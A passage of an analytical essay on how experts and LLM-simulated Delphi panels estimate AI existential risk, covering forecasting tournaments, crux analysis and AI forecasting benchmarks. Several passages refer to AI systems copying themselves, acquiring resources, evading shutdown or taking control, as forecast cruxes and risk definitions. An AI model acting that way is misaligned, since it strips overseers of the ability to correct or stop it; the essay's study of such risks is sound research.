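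LEAP's experts had also expected slower progress on FrontierMath. Their median forecast in 2025 was a score of 75 per cent by 2030. They gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, and a quarter of them put the chance below 30 per cent. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI. The next day, the community around Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

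Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the experts' overall record is not a reason to trust their view of the risk more. They did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on other subjects. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60, while the true figure was 0.01. The experts were also less accurate on the price of green hydrogen. They had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

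Individual forecasters of either kind also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

### Why this does not settle 2100

Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk. When the Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy, the most accurate group did not lean towards either camp. Neither camp had predicted the near future consistently better, so the results did not make either camp's estimate for 2100 more credible.

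The four AI outcomes in the table are also closer to one test than to four independent ones. All four happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected, so someone who underestimated that improvement would get all four wrong.

The forecasts that failed were about how fast AI would improve, but the two camps disagree mainly about what happens once it is very capable. In 2023, the sceptics already put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90 per cent. Learning that powerful AI may come sooner need not make them think it is more likely to pursue lethal goals.

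Pace still matters because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. The LEAP medians help illustrate how much. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent after slow progress and 10 per cent after rapid progress, ignoring anything in between for simplicity. If the events of 2025 and 2026 raise their probability of rapid progress from 20 to 60 per cent, their overall estimate of the risk rises from 3.6 to 6.8 per cent. That is a substantial revision, but it would close very little of a hundredfold gap.

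Many more of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent. The answer will further test views about the pace of AI progress. Evidence about danger would have to come from elsewhere, such as tests of whether AI systems try to avoid being shut down. The sceptics said in 2023 that such tests would sway them more than theoretical arguments.

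### Why the groups did not converge

Lack of effort is a weak explanation for the disagreement in the 2023 group, whose members each put in 25 to 100 hours. It may explain more of the disagreement among AI researchers at large. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, found that they clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The experts who were least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with such concepts.

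Field's result does not show that learning the concepts would make people worry. People who think the danger is remote have little reason to read about it, so their opinion could just as easily explain their unfamiliarity as result from it. The sceptics of 2023 did the reading, and their final estimate of the risk was 0.12 per cent.

The Institute's account emphasises differences in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. These starting points affect how people judge new arguments, which would explain why each group could follow the other's reasoning without being persuaded by it.

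This fits the evidence, but the project covered only one subject. One commenter observed that the concerned group may trust long arguments in general, or may trust this one because they are attached to its conclusion. Another suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves, since people who predict an unprecedented event have to argue for it step by step, while doubters can point to history. Repeating the exercise on a topic where the same people have no stake would help distinguish these explanations.

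Selection explains a good deal of the gap's size. The organisers looked for people who disagreed strongly, and the resulting ratio of medians was about twenty times the ratio in the tournament, where nobody had chosen superforecasters for their scepticism. Selection explains less of why the gap persisted. People chosen for extreme views may well be unusually hard to persuade, but the broader tournament group barely changed their views either.

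Peer loyalty is harder to assess. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The Institute thinks this is probably because participants would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence, but they might also just want to agree with their friends. Either motive could cause a deadlock in which everyone waits for trusted colleagues to change their minds first, and a whole camp keeps its position even though many members privately doubt it. An anonymous Delphi panel would be a good way to find out whether this is happening, provided that its members trusted the anonymity.

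Unclear questions also contributed to the dispute, but they don't fully explain it. The 2023 project defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with a population below one million or an economy under $1 trillion a year. One commenter said this covered only about a quarter of the catastrophes they expected from AI. In most of the rest, they expected machines to take control of the future while the economy grew and many people survived. Another panellist with the same fears might have counted those outcomes and given an answer four times as high.

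The organisers checked how much the definition mattered by asking about the death of more than 60 per cent of people within five years. The ratio between the groups' medians fell from 167 to 32, so the stricter definition had exaggerated the disagreement when measured as a ratio, but the gap in percentage points widened from 20 to 31. Better wording would make the answers easier to compare, but the groups would still disagree widely.

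The evidence favours differences in worldview as the main reason argument achieved so little. It also suggests that the selection of participants made the gap look wider than it is among experts as a whole. However, the case for worldview rests largely on 22 people's accounts of their own reasoning, and nobody has run the experiment that would distinguish differences in worldview from loyalty to a camp.

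### What an average of two camps describes

Panellists mostly did not give in to the majority on AI risk, although facilitators usually worry that they will. The greater danger is that a single figure combines views that have not converged at all.

The 2023 results show the relative size of the two problems. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 11 members of each group gave their group's final median as their estimate. The mean of the 22 estimates is then about 10 per cent, half the concerned group's figure and more than eighty times the sceptics'. If conformity had caused the entire fall in the concerned group's median, from 25 to 20 per cent, it would have lowered the overall mean by 2.5 points.

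Recruiting a different mix of members could easily have changed the result more. The mean would have been 13.7 per cent with 15 concerned members and 7 sceptics, and 6.4 per cent with 7 concerned members and 15 sceptics. The median would have been 20 per cent with 12 concerned members and 10 sceptics, and 0.12 per cent with 10 concerned members and 12 sceptics.

A facilitator who brings together known opponents on AI risk should worry first about the mix of people. Conformity may be the larger problem on panels whose members have no public position and belong to no camp. Pooling the answers in 2023 would also have hidden the most useful finding, that the two groups agreed about the arrival of powerful AI but disagreed about what it would do.

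## Panels made of language models

A facilitator who replaces experts with language models can choose any balance of sceptical and concerned panellists, and none will decline the invitation or miss a round. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025), an early study with no human panellists, lists the lack of drop-out among the method's advantages. It also calls the bandwagon effect negligible, on the grounds that simulated panellists do not differ in strength of personality. Later experiments contradict that claim, since some simulated panels converged on the group's figure more sharply than people did.

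### How a simulated Delphi runs

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes and tests the most thoroughly documented version. The facilitator first writes a persona for each panellist, a short description of an expert's job, background and way of reasoning. For questions about cybercrime, Lorenz and Fritz used five personas, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The facilitator also prepares an evidence pack with the question, its assumptions and the relevant data.

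In the first round, a language model receives the evidence pack in a separate conversation for each persona. Each conversation produces an estimate, a plausible range and a written rationale. Another copy of the model then acts as mediator. It summarises the anonymous estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower figures, and is instructed not to recommend one. Each simulated panellist reads the summary and revises or confirms its estimate. The facilitator averages the final estimates, or takes their median if a few very large ones would dominate the average.

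Lorenz and Fritz repeated one human study with a panel of language models in five minutes, for $1.69. A three-round study with people typically takes three to four months.

Other designs differ in how they vary the panellists. The early study used one small model in every role and drew each panellist's nationality, education and specialism at random. Khan and Prithula's *PSI-Delphi* instead uses three models from different developers. Each model must restate the task before scoring anything, and the facilitator excludes any that get it wrong. The mediator passes on the models' reasons word for word, which avoids errors from summarising. But the rounds continue until the models agree, on questions that have no known answer, so the design has to use agreement as a proxy for accuracy.

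### Tests against known results

Nobody can observe the true probability that a given cyberattack will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested their panels on figures they could check. They used three benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, that measure how well AI agents deal with security flaws. They hid one agent's success rate, showed the simulated panellists the other results with a description of each agent, and asked them to estimate it. The table gives the results for panels running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced.

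| Benchmark | Correlation with the true figures (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Average error in points (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Error from guessing the average of the other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

A correlation of 1 means that estimates rise and fall exactly in step with the true figures, but every estimate could still be half the true figure, so the average error matters too. On BountyBench, part of the high correlation comes from knowing that agents find it easier to repair flaws than to detect them. Within a single type of task, the correlation averaged 0.71.

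The models had not simply memorised the answers. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models for the Cybench results without supplying evidence, the average error was 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus. But the panels did depend on recognising the agents. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22.

The simulated panellists were much worse at estimating their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true figure only 39 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as calibrated intervals, but anyone planning for a bad outcome needs a reliable range at least as much as a good central estimate.

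These tests also used a single round of answers with no mediator. The high correlations are therefore evidence for the models' first estimates, but they do not show whether feedback improves them.

### Human and simulated estimates of cyber risk

Researchers on AI risk are interested in simulated panellists mainly because human experts are scarce and expensive. A quantitative risk model breaks an attack into steps and requires a number for each. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that a model often has tens of these numbers, and that experts must estimate each one for five levels of AI capability. With 30 numbers and two rounds, each expert would give 300 estimates.

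In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts for only one of these numbers, the probability that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with an AI system's help. They told the experts that the probability without AI was 25 per cent, and described the hardest Cybench task the system could solve. The experts estimated 30 to 35 per cent with the models of the time, and 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

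Seven experts, in two groups, finished the study. Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to a GPT-5.1 panel, whose estimates differed from the first group's by 5.0 percentage points on average, compared with 16.6 between the two human groups.

This comparison makes the simulated panel look better than it is. If its estimates were 5.0 points from one group's, they must have been at least 11.6 points from the other's. The Opus panel's estimates were 12.8 points from the first group's. Such small groups are also a weak standard. Murray and colleagues excluded two experts' answers from their own analysis because those experts had misread the question.

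Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made a broader comparison of simulated panellists with experts. Nine experts estimated the parts of a ransomware model in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The simulated panellists gave similar probabilities but often much lower estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers, which made their total risk estimate lower. The gap widened as the AI system in the scenario became more capable. The simulated panellists also expressed less uncertainty than the experts, especially about the most capable systems.

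Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with their own panels. The table shows the median answers for the most capable AI system. The third column is the product of the first two.

| | Criminal groups | Attempts per group per year | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures, without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 panel | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
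| Opus 4.1 panel | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

The risk model multiplies these quantities by the chance of success and the damage per attack, so an error in any of them changes the total proportionally. The two simulated panels' estimates differ by a factor of 19, with one above the human experts' and the other below, so a facilitator can't correct simulated estimates by a fixed amount. The rationales, where a facilitator of a human panel would look for the crux, don't explain the gap. On these questions, every second-round rationale from both simulated panels mentioned a limit such as law enforcement or a saturated market.

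How far a question extrapolates from known cases seems to matter more than its subject. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For the year 2300 under strong warming, the medians of the two simulated panels differed by a factor of 2.6. Across all three studies, the simulated panels stayed closest to the human experts near known starting figures and diverged from them on longer extrapolations.

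### How feedback erased the personas

In the ransomware study, personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after the mediator's summary. The same persona running on different models differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after it. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the choice of persona from the start, and after the summary the personas made almost no difference. In the malware study, Lorenz and Fritz also replaced the five personas with five identical superforecasters, which changed the panel's estimates by only 3.0 points on GPT-5.1 and 1.9 on Opus.

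The difference between models may have persisted only because each panel ran on a single model and never received the other panel's figures. Feedback in a mixed panel might have reduced it too.

The human panel also converged, but its members' figures differed much more at the start. The table uses Lorenz and Fritz's measure of the spread of figures within each panel.

| Panel | First round | Second round | Fall |
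|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.73 | 0.55 | 25% |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 20% |

The GPT-5.1 panel's answers varied little to begin with, so they had little room to converge. About half of all the model rationales cited the panel's average or other feedback, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the human ones.

On one question, feedback led a simulated panellist to abandon the correct answer. According to the evidence pack, 30 per cent of ransomware victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The human experts took the question to be about the second figure, as intended. On each simulated panel, four of the five panellists multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The fifth panellist on the Opus panel answered $575,000. The mediator then reported an average of $254,000 and noted that one expert was much higher. That panellist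 cut its estimate to $275,000, moving 93 per cent of the way to the average, and explained, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom. Should moderate downward." The fifth panellist on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and correctly identified the different readings as the likely cause of the gap.

When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten simulated panellists gave first estimates within 6 per cent of $550,000. This is a good reason to run a simulated panel before the human one. A trial costing a few dollars might have exposed the ambiguity in LEAP's question about rapid AI progress, though a wording that is clear to a model may still confuse a person.

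The ransom case also suggests a reason to doubt that feedback helps a panel of this kind at all. Human panellists can learn from one another because they know different things. Five copies of one model have the same training and the same evidence pack, so a summary of their answers can't give any of them a new fact. It can pass on a line of reasoning that only one copy followed, but in the ransom case the one panellist with the right reasoning gave way to the other four.

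### Which disagreement signals uncertainty

A narrow final spread on a simulated panel may mean very little, though readers of a Delphi report often take it as a sign that the experts are fairly sure. Suppose five personas on one model put a risk at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 per cent, while the same personas on another model put it at 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17 per cent. If feedback removes four fifths of the spread within each panel, the first ends between 9.6 and 10.4 per cent and the second between 14.6 and 15.4. Each panel alone appears to have estimated the risk to within a percentage point, but their averages still differ by five points.

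Feedback made the answers more alike without adding any evidence about the risk, so the first-round spread is a better guide to uncertainty than the final spread. The difference between models is even more informative, because it shows how much the answer depends on the facilitator's choice of model. Lorenz and Fritz recommend both over the final spread, but add that even the first-round spread shows only where uncertainty is greatest, not how large it is.

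Shared mistakes are the reason for that limit. Suppose each panellist's error has a variance of *σ*², and the errors of any two panellists have a correlation of *ρ*. For a panel of *n*:

variance of the average's error = *σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*)

expected variance of estimates within the panel ≈ *σ*² × (1 − *ρ*)

If *ρ* is 0.6, five panellists provide about as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and a thousand provide less than 1.7 would. The spread within the panel reflects only about 40 per cent of each panellist's error variance, because a shared mistake shifts every estimate in the same direction. Adding simulated panellists costs almost nothing, but after the first few they contribute very little.

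The value of 0.6 is invented, but several experiments suggest that the real correlation is high. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (Patel, 2026) gave three copies of a small model different roles, such as methodical solver and sceptical verifier, and tested them on 100 school mathematics problems. The similarity of their written reasoning averaged 0.888, where 1 means identical. By another measure, the three copies provided about as much variety as two distinct solvers would. Part of this similarity must come from working on the same problem, and Patel had no human group for comparison. The ransom question is better evidence that models from different companies share errors, since models from two developers made the same mistake equally often.

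Simulated survey respondents have a related fault. Lorenz and Fritz cite a 2024 study by James Bisbee and colleagues in which the simulated answers matched real people's on average but varied too little.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compared groups of five AI agents with real citizens' assemblies on 12 topics, such as climate policy and healthcare. The agents answered the same surveys as the citizens before and after discussion. The study included 1,980 runs, some without discussion for comparison. At the start, two agents' answers were about 6.5 apart on a standard measure of distance, while two citizens' were 18.8 apart. Mixing models from different developers raised the agents' figure only to about 9.5. Flechtner switched off the random variation in the models' output, which may explain some of the gap.

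Flechtner's agents, however, moved slightly further apart in their answers during discussion, while the citizens moved closer together. This may be because the agents only exchanged arguments, whereas a Delphi mediator also supplies an average to move towards. If so, a facilitator could preserve more of the disagreement on a simulated panel by circulating the reasons without the figures.

### How well models forecast

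AI systems have become very good forecasters despite their weaknesses as panellists. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with people on ForecastBench, a continuing test that takes half its questions from data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In the Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters still led the best models by 0.017 points on the Brier scale, and the Institute expected the models to catch up in November 2026.

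The Forecasting Research Institute announced the change sooner than that, in July 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The test found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters (*p* = 0.41), but this does not show that they were equally accurate.

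Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the claim. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The human figures date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and without their usual discussion and updating. The AI systems answered later questions, so comparing the two relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's earlier post, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, notes that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by chance. The Institute itself warned that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

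Another objection is that the benchmark gives forecasters a recent market price on market questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were clearly less accurate than the market and none was reliably more accurate. The Institute's own basic models scored 68.1 when they had the price, and would have scored 70.9 by repeating it. Without the price they scored 51.5, barely better than the 50 that a forecaster would get by always answering 50 per cent. The superforecasters also had the price, so this does not undermine the claim of parity, but it does show that much of a good score can come from the market price rather than the forecaster's own judgement.

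A more recent contest avoids the problem of old human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems on the same questions. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance. They had led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, so adding weaker forecasters made the AI team worse.

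de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a change of mind on the same question. In 2025 de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. By August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament, and de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, judged them close to top human performance. On questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems are now roughly level with the best people.

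### Risks with no record

That success is a weak reason to trust a model's estimate of existential risk. The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament had similar near-term records but very different estimates of extinction risk, and two models with identical scores on ForecastBench could differ just as much. A facilitator can easily check this by asking the ten highest-scoring models for their estimates for 2100. If the answers ranged from 0.1 to 20 per cent, forecasting skill would not be enough to settle the question.

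Panels of language models asked about AI catastrophe also lack the help that made the models accurate elsewhere. The Lorenz and Fritz panels could place an unfamiliar AI agent because they recognised closely related agents, and most systems on ForecastBench had access to a market price. There is no list of past AI catastrophes from which a panel could infer a missing entry, and prediction markets can't usefully price extinction.

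A model was probably trained on many published estimates of AI risk, so a simulated panel that matches a human panel's median may only be repeating those estimates. A facilitator could test for this by giving the model two evidence packs with the same facts, one about AI and the other about an invented technology. If the estimate falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent when the name changes, much of the original figure came from the debate about AI rather than the facts in the pack. The test is imperfect because a capable model may recognise that the invented technology is AI.

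*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that simulated experts could replace or supplement human experts, and recommends a structured process such as Delphi. The evidence favours using them as a supplement. Simulated panellists could fill in the dozens of minor numbers in a risk model, and people could then review the ones that affect the result most. Lorenz and Fritz also showed that simulated panels can update an estimate quickly. When they added observations made after the 2019 ice-sheet study to the evidence pack, the GPT-5.1 panel's medians fell by 11 to 28 per cent. The recommendation to copy Delphi is less convincing, because the simulated panels lost most of their variety in the feedback rounds.

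### Views that are rare in the training text

Giving agents personas can make a panel more varied without making it more realistic. In a small trial, Flechtner sorted real citizens' survey answers into five clusters, described each cluster's values and gave one description to each agent. The distance between agents rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the 18.8 between the citizens. Discussion brought the citizens' policy preferences closer together, more than it did their views of the arguments. The agents came to agree more about the arguments, but their preferences hardly moved. The trial covered only three topics and two models, but it suggests that an agent can express a group's values without weighing them as the group would.

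A panel of language models may leave out a view that few people have written down. If the view makes up 2 per cent of the text on a subject, even a model that reproduced opinions in exactly that proportion would omit it from 83 per cent of nine-member panels (0.98⁹). The facilitator could write a persona who holds the view, but only after learning that it exists. On AI risk, this could affect both sides, because many sceptics have published little and a safety researcher's newest worry may not have reached print.

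If someone has explained a rare view, the facilitator can include the explanation in the evidence pack, and a model can probably restate it well. Applying the view to a new question is harder. To test whether a model can do this, the facilitator could ask an expert with unusual views to answer twenty questions with reasons, then show the model ten of the answers and have it predict the other ten. The model should predict them better than the median answer of the expert's own camp does. If that median misses the expert's answers by 8 percentage points on average and the model misses by 7, the model has learned little beyond which camp the expert belongs to. An average miss of 2 points would show that it had captured much of the expert's own reasoning, though the facilitator would still have had to find that expert first.

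## Reporting disagreement without averaging it away

A final report that gives only a median or a mean won't show a rare view, even if the facilitator found an expert who holds it. Some methods therefore aim to record each position, how many experts hold it, and what would change their minds, instead of producing a single estimate.

### The policy Delphi

Murray Turoff introduced the policy Delphi in 1969 for questions on which, in his words, "there are no experts, only informed advocates and referees". Its purpose is to give a decision-maker the strongest opposing cases. The panel may happen to agree, but some sponsors ask for a design that makes agreement unlikely.

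The facilitator first states the issue and lists the options, then finds out where the panel already agrees. In the remaining rounds, the facilitator collects the reasons for disagreement, asks the panel to judge them, and returns to the options. Panellists rate each option for desirability and feasibility, and each argument for importance and for their confidence that it is true. Arguments need both ratings because a panellist may think an argument is false but still important, since other people believe it. The scales have four points and no neutral middle, so panellists must lean one way unless they answer "no judgment".

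Turoff also describes a measure of polarisation. The facilitator averages the ratings within each subgroup, then adds up the differences between every pair of averages. Suppose company employees, academics and campaigners rate an argument at 3.5, 3 and 1 on average. The differences are 0.5, 2.5 and 2, so the argument scores 5. An argument that all three groups rate at 2.5 has the same overall average but scores 0.

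According to Turoff, panellists with strong views tend to assume after the first vote that their opponents have misunderstood the problem. They don't start to answer the other side's arguments carefully until the third round. Some panels that begin in agreement end in disagreement because members discover the issue is harder than they thought. Turoff also warns that dissenters often drop out if the facilitator does not explore their view, which leaves an "artificial" consensus.

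Delphi panels produce a lot of text. In a 1970 study of civil defence policy, panellists received about seventy items and generated about eight times as much material. The facilitators had to condense it by hand, work that a language model could now share.

Evidence that the policy Delphi leads to better decisions is thin and comes mostly from people who ran such studies. Critcher and Gladstone (1998), in *Utilizing the Delphi Technique in Policy Discussion*, used a Delphi survey to explore how British electricity suppliers should treat customers in debt. They recommend the technique for contentious issues on which meetings are impractical or unlikely to produce accurate information. Turoff recounts a less successful study in San Mateo County, California, where about 80 local people voted on options for county government. The organisers never explored the reasons for disagreement, so the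 study showed where people differed but gave them no way to resolve their differences.

### Grouping the answers

Later designs use statistics to find the positions. In 2003 the Finnish researcher Petri Tapio proposed a "disaggregative" policy Delphi, which applies cluster analysis to panellists' answers and builds a separate scenario from each group of similar answers. Polis, an online tool that organisers in Taiwan have used for public consultations, lets participants vote on each other's short statements and groups those who vote alike. It also shows which statements have support in every group.

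The clusters depend on how the program measures distance between answers. The nine invented panellists answered 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 10, 20, 25 and 40 per cent. K-means, a common method, splits the answers so that the squared distances within each cluster are as small as possible. If distance is measured in percentage points, it puts the panellist at 10 per cent with the five sceptics, because 10 is closer to 1 than to 20, but if distance is measured in ratios, it puts the same person with the concerned group. The program would also return two clusters if the answers were spread evenly, so the facilitator should always publish the individual answers too.

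### A list of cruxes

Panellists can have the same estimate for different reasons, so a map also needs to show what their estimates depend on. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports forecasts on the most promising ones. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen. The table gives each group's median answers for five of the events, in per cent.

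| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens, if not | Sceptical: chance of event | Sceptical: risk if it happens, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25 | 25, 22.8 | 1 | 1, 0.1 |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20 | 6, 32.4 | 3 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30 | 28, 16.7 | 5 | 1, 0.02 |
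| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5 | 40, 18.9 | 2 | 0.2, 0.12 |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10 | 20, 23.8 | 20 | 0.12, 0.1 |

The columns don't combine exactly because each figure is a separate median, but they explain much more of the disagreement than the groups' final medians of 20 and 0.12 per cent. The median sceptic would not change their view if prominent alignment researchers became less worried, but would become ten times more worried if evaluators found the dangerous abilities.

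The event in the last row appears to have happened. The question covers the Millennium Prize Problems that were unsolved in 2023, including the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026, the Lean community certified that the proof of the hypothesis found with Claude was correct, though a panel would still have to judge that AI had supplied the key steps. Neither group had expected such an event to change its estimate much. The organisers could now ask the 22 participants for new estimates and check whether the changes match what the participants predicted.

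### Why an informative crux may not narrow the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with two examples, and in each the person gives the crux a 20 per cent chance of happening. A concerned person who puts the risk at 25 per cent would lower that to 6.2 per cent if the crux happened and raise it to 29.7 per cent if it did not. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent would raise that to 3.37 per cent if the crux happened and lower it to 0.41 per cent if it did not. The crux could be the same event for both people. For example, if engineers caught a dangerous AI system in time, that might reassure the concerned person and alarm the sceptic.

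| In per cent | Concerned person | Sceptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| If the crux happens | 6.2 | 3.37 | 2.83 |
| If it does not | 29.7 | 0.41 | 29.29 |
| Average, weighted 20 to 80 | 25 | 1 | 24 |

The gap narrows to 2.83 points if the crux happens, which has a 20% probability, and widens to 29.29 points if it does not. The expected gap is therefore still 24 points.

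A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by their probabilities. If a concerned person and a sceptic use the same weights, the average difference between their later estimates should therefore equal the difference now. If their order reverses in one outcome, the expected size of the gap is larger than the current gap. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the concerned person moves to 1 per cent and the sceptic to 4.2, and an 80 per cent chance that they move to 31 and 0.2. Their current estimates should then be 25 and 1 per cent, a gap of 24 points, while the expected size of the gap is 0.2 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 30.8, or about 25.3 points.

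A crux can therefore narrow the gap in expectation only if the two people give it different probabilities. Let *q* be the probability that each person gives the crux. As long as their order does not reverse:

narrowing the sceptic expects = (concerned *q* − sceptic's *q*) × (concerned estimate if it happens − concerned estimate if not)

narrowing the concerned person expects = (concerned *q* − sceptic's *q*) × (sceptic's estimate if it happens − sceptic's estimate if not)

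Each person expects their own estimate to stay the same on average, so if they expect the gap to narrow, they must expect the other person's estimate to move. Rosenberg and colleagues give an extreme example in which Alice puts the risk at 1 per cent and Bob at 40. Both would say 90 per cent if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1 per cent if it does not. But Alice gives such growth a 1 per cent chance and Bob gives it 44 per cent. They disagree only about growth, so the gap between their estimates will almost disappear once they know whether it has happened.

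### How the project measured cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures. Value of information is how much a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty about the larger question. With *p* as the current estimate and *q* as the probability of the crux:

value of information = *H*(*p*) − [*q* × *H*(*p* if it happens) + (1 − *q*) × *H*(*p* if it does not)]

*H* is the entropy, −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is zero when someone is certain and largest at 50 per cent. Dividing the result by *H*(*p*) gives the crux's value as a share of the value of an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. In the 24-point example, that share is about 5 per cent for the concerned person and a little over 9 per cent for the sceptic. These shares match those for the best crux of a typical participant in each group, but the crux would not bring the two people any closer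 in expectation.

Value of discrimination measures how much learning the answer to a crux is expected to reduce disagreement between two people. It compares their disagreement now with their average disagreement after the answer, weighted by a compromise between their probabilities for the crux. A negative value means they would probably end up further apart.

The best result came from the question about AI that can copy itself and evade shutdown. It was the most unifying question for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, all of which Rosenberg and colleagues examined. In the median pair, the sceptic (pseudonym Blake) put the risk at 0.2 per cent and the concerned participant (Yael) put it at 22.9. Answering the question would be expected to narrow their gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5 per cent. The researchers measured this fall on a logarithmic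 scale. A plain weighted average of the gaps in points gives about 21.7.

Blake gave a 15 per cent chance that the evaluators would find something, and Yael gave 31.5 per cent. Yael's estimate of the risk would be 30.5 per cent if they did and 19.4 per cent if they did not. Blake should therefore expect the gap between their risk estimates to narrow by about 1.8 points, which is the difference between their probabilities of a finding (0.165) multiplied by the difference between Yael's two risk estimates (11.1 points). Yael should expect almost no narrowing, because Blake's risk estimate would barely change either way. The gap would narrow mainly if the evaluators found nothing and Yael became less worried.

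A short list of cruxes will probably never close a gap of this size. The Forecasting Research Institute reasons that if one question could close it, the two sides would already disagree less. A sceptic's current estimate also limits how far they can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently believe there is more than a 10 per cent chance that they will later raise it to 1 per cent. A list of cruxes is therefore more useful for explaining a disagreement than for resolving it.

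### An AI-assisted procedure

A facilitator could combine these methods and use a language model for much of the reading and drafting. The facilitator would first lock each panellist's answers and rationale, before panellists see one another's. The final report should print these answers beside the later ones, so that readers can see what panellists thought before the group or the model influenced them.

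The model can then look for disagreements that are only verbal. If one panellist counts an AI takeover with many survivors as a catastrophe and another does not, the facilitator asks both for estimates under each definition, and any difference that disappears was verbal. Answers to conditional questions can also be ambiguous. If someone's risk estimate rises on the assumption that the United States regulates AI, they may think that regulation is harmful, or that governments would regulate only after something alarming had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues think most of their participants meant the second, but their question allowed both interpretations.

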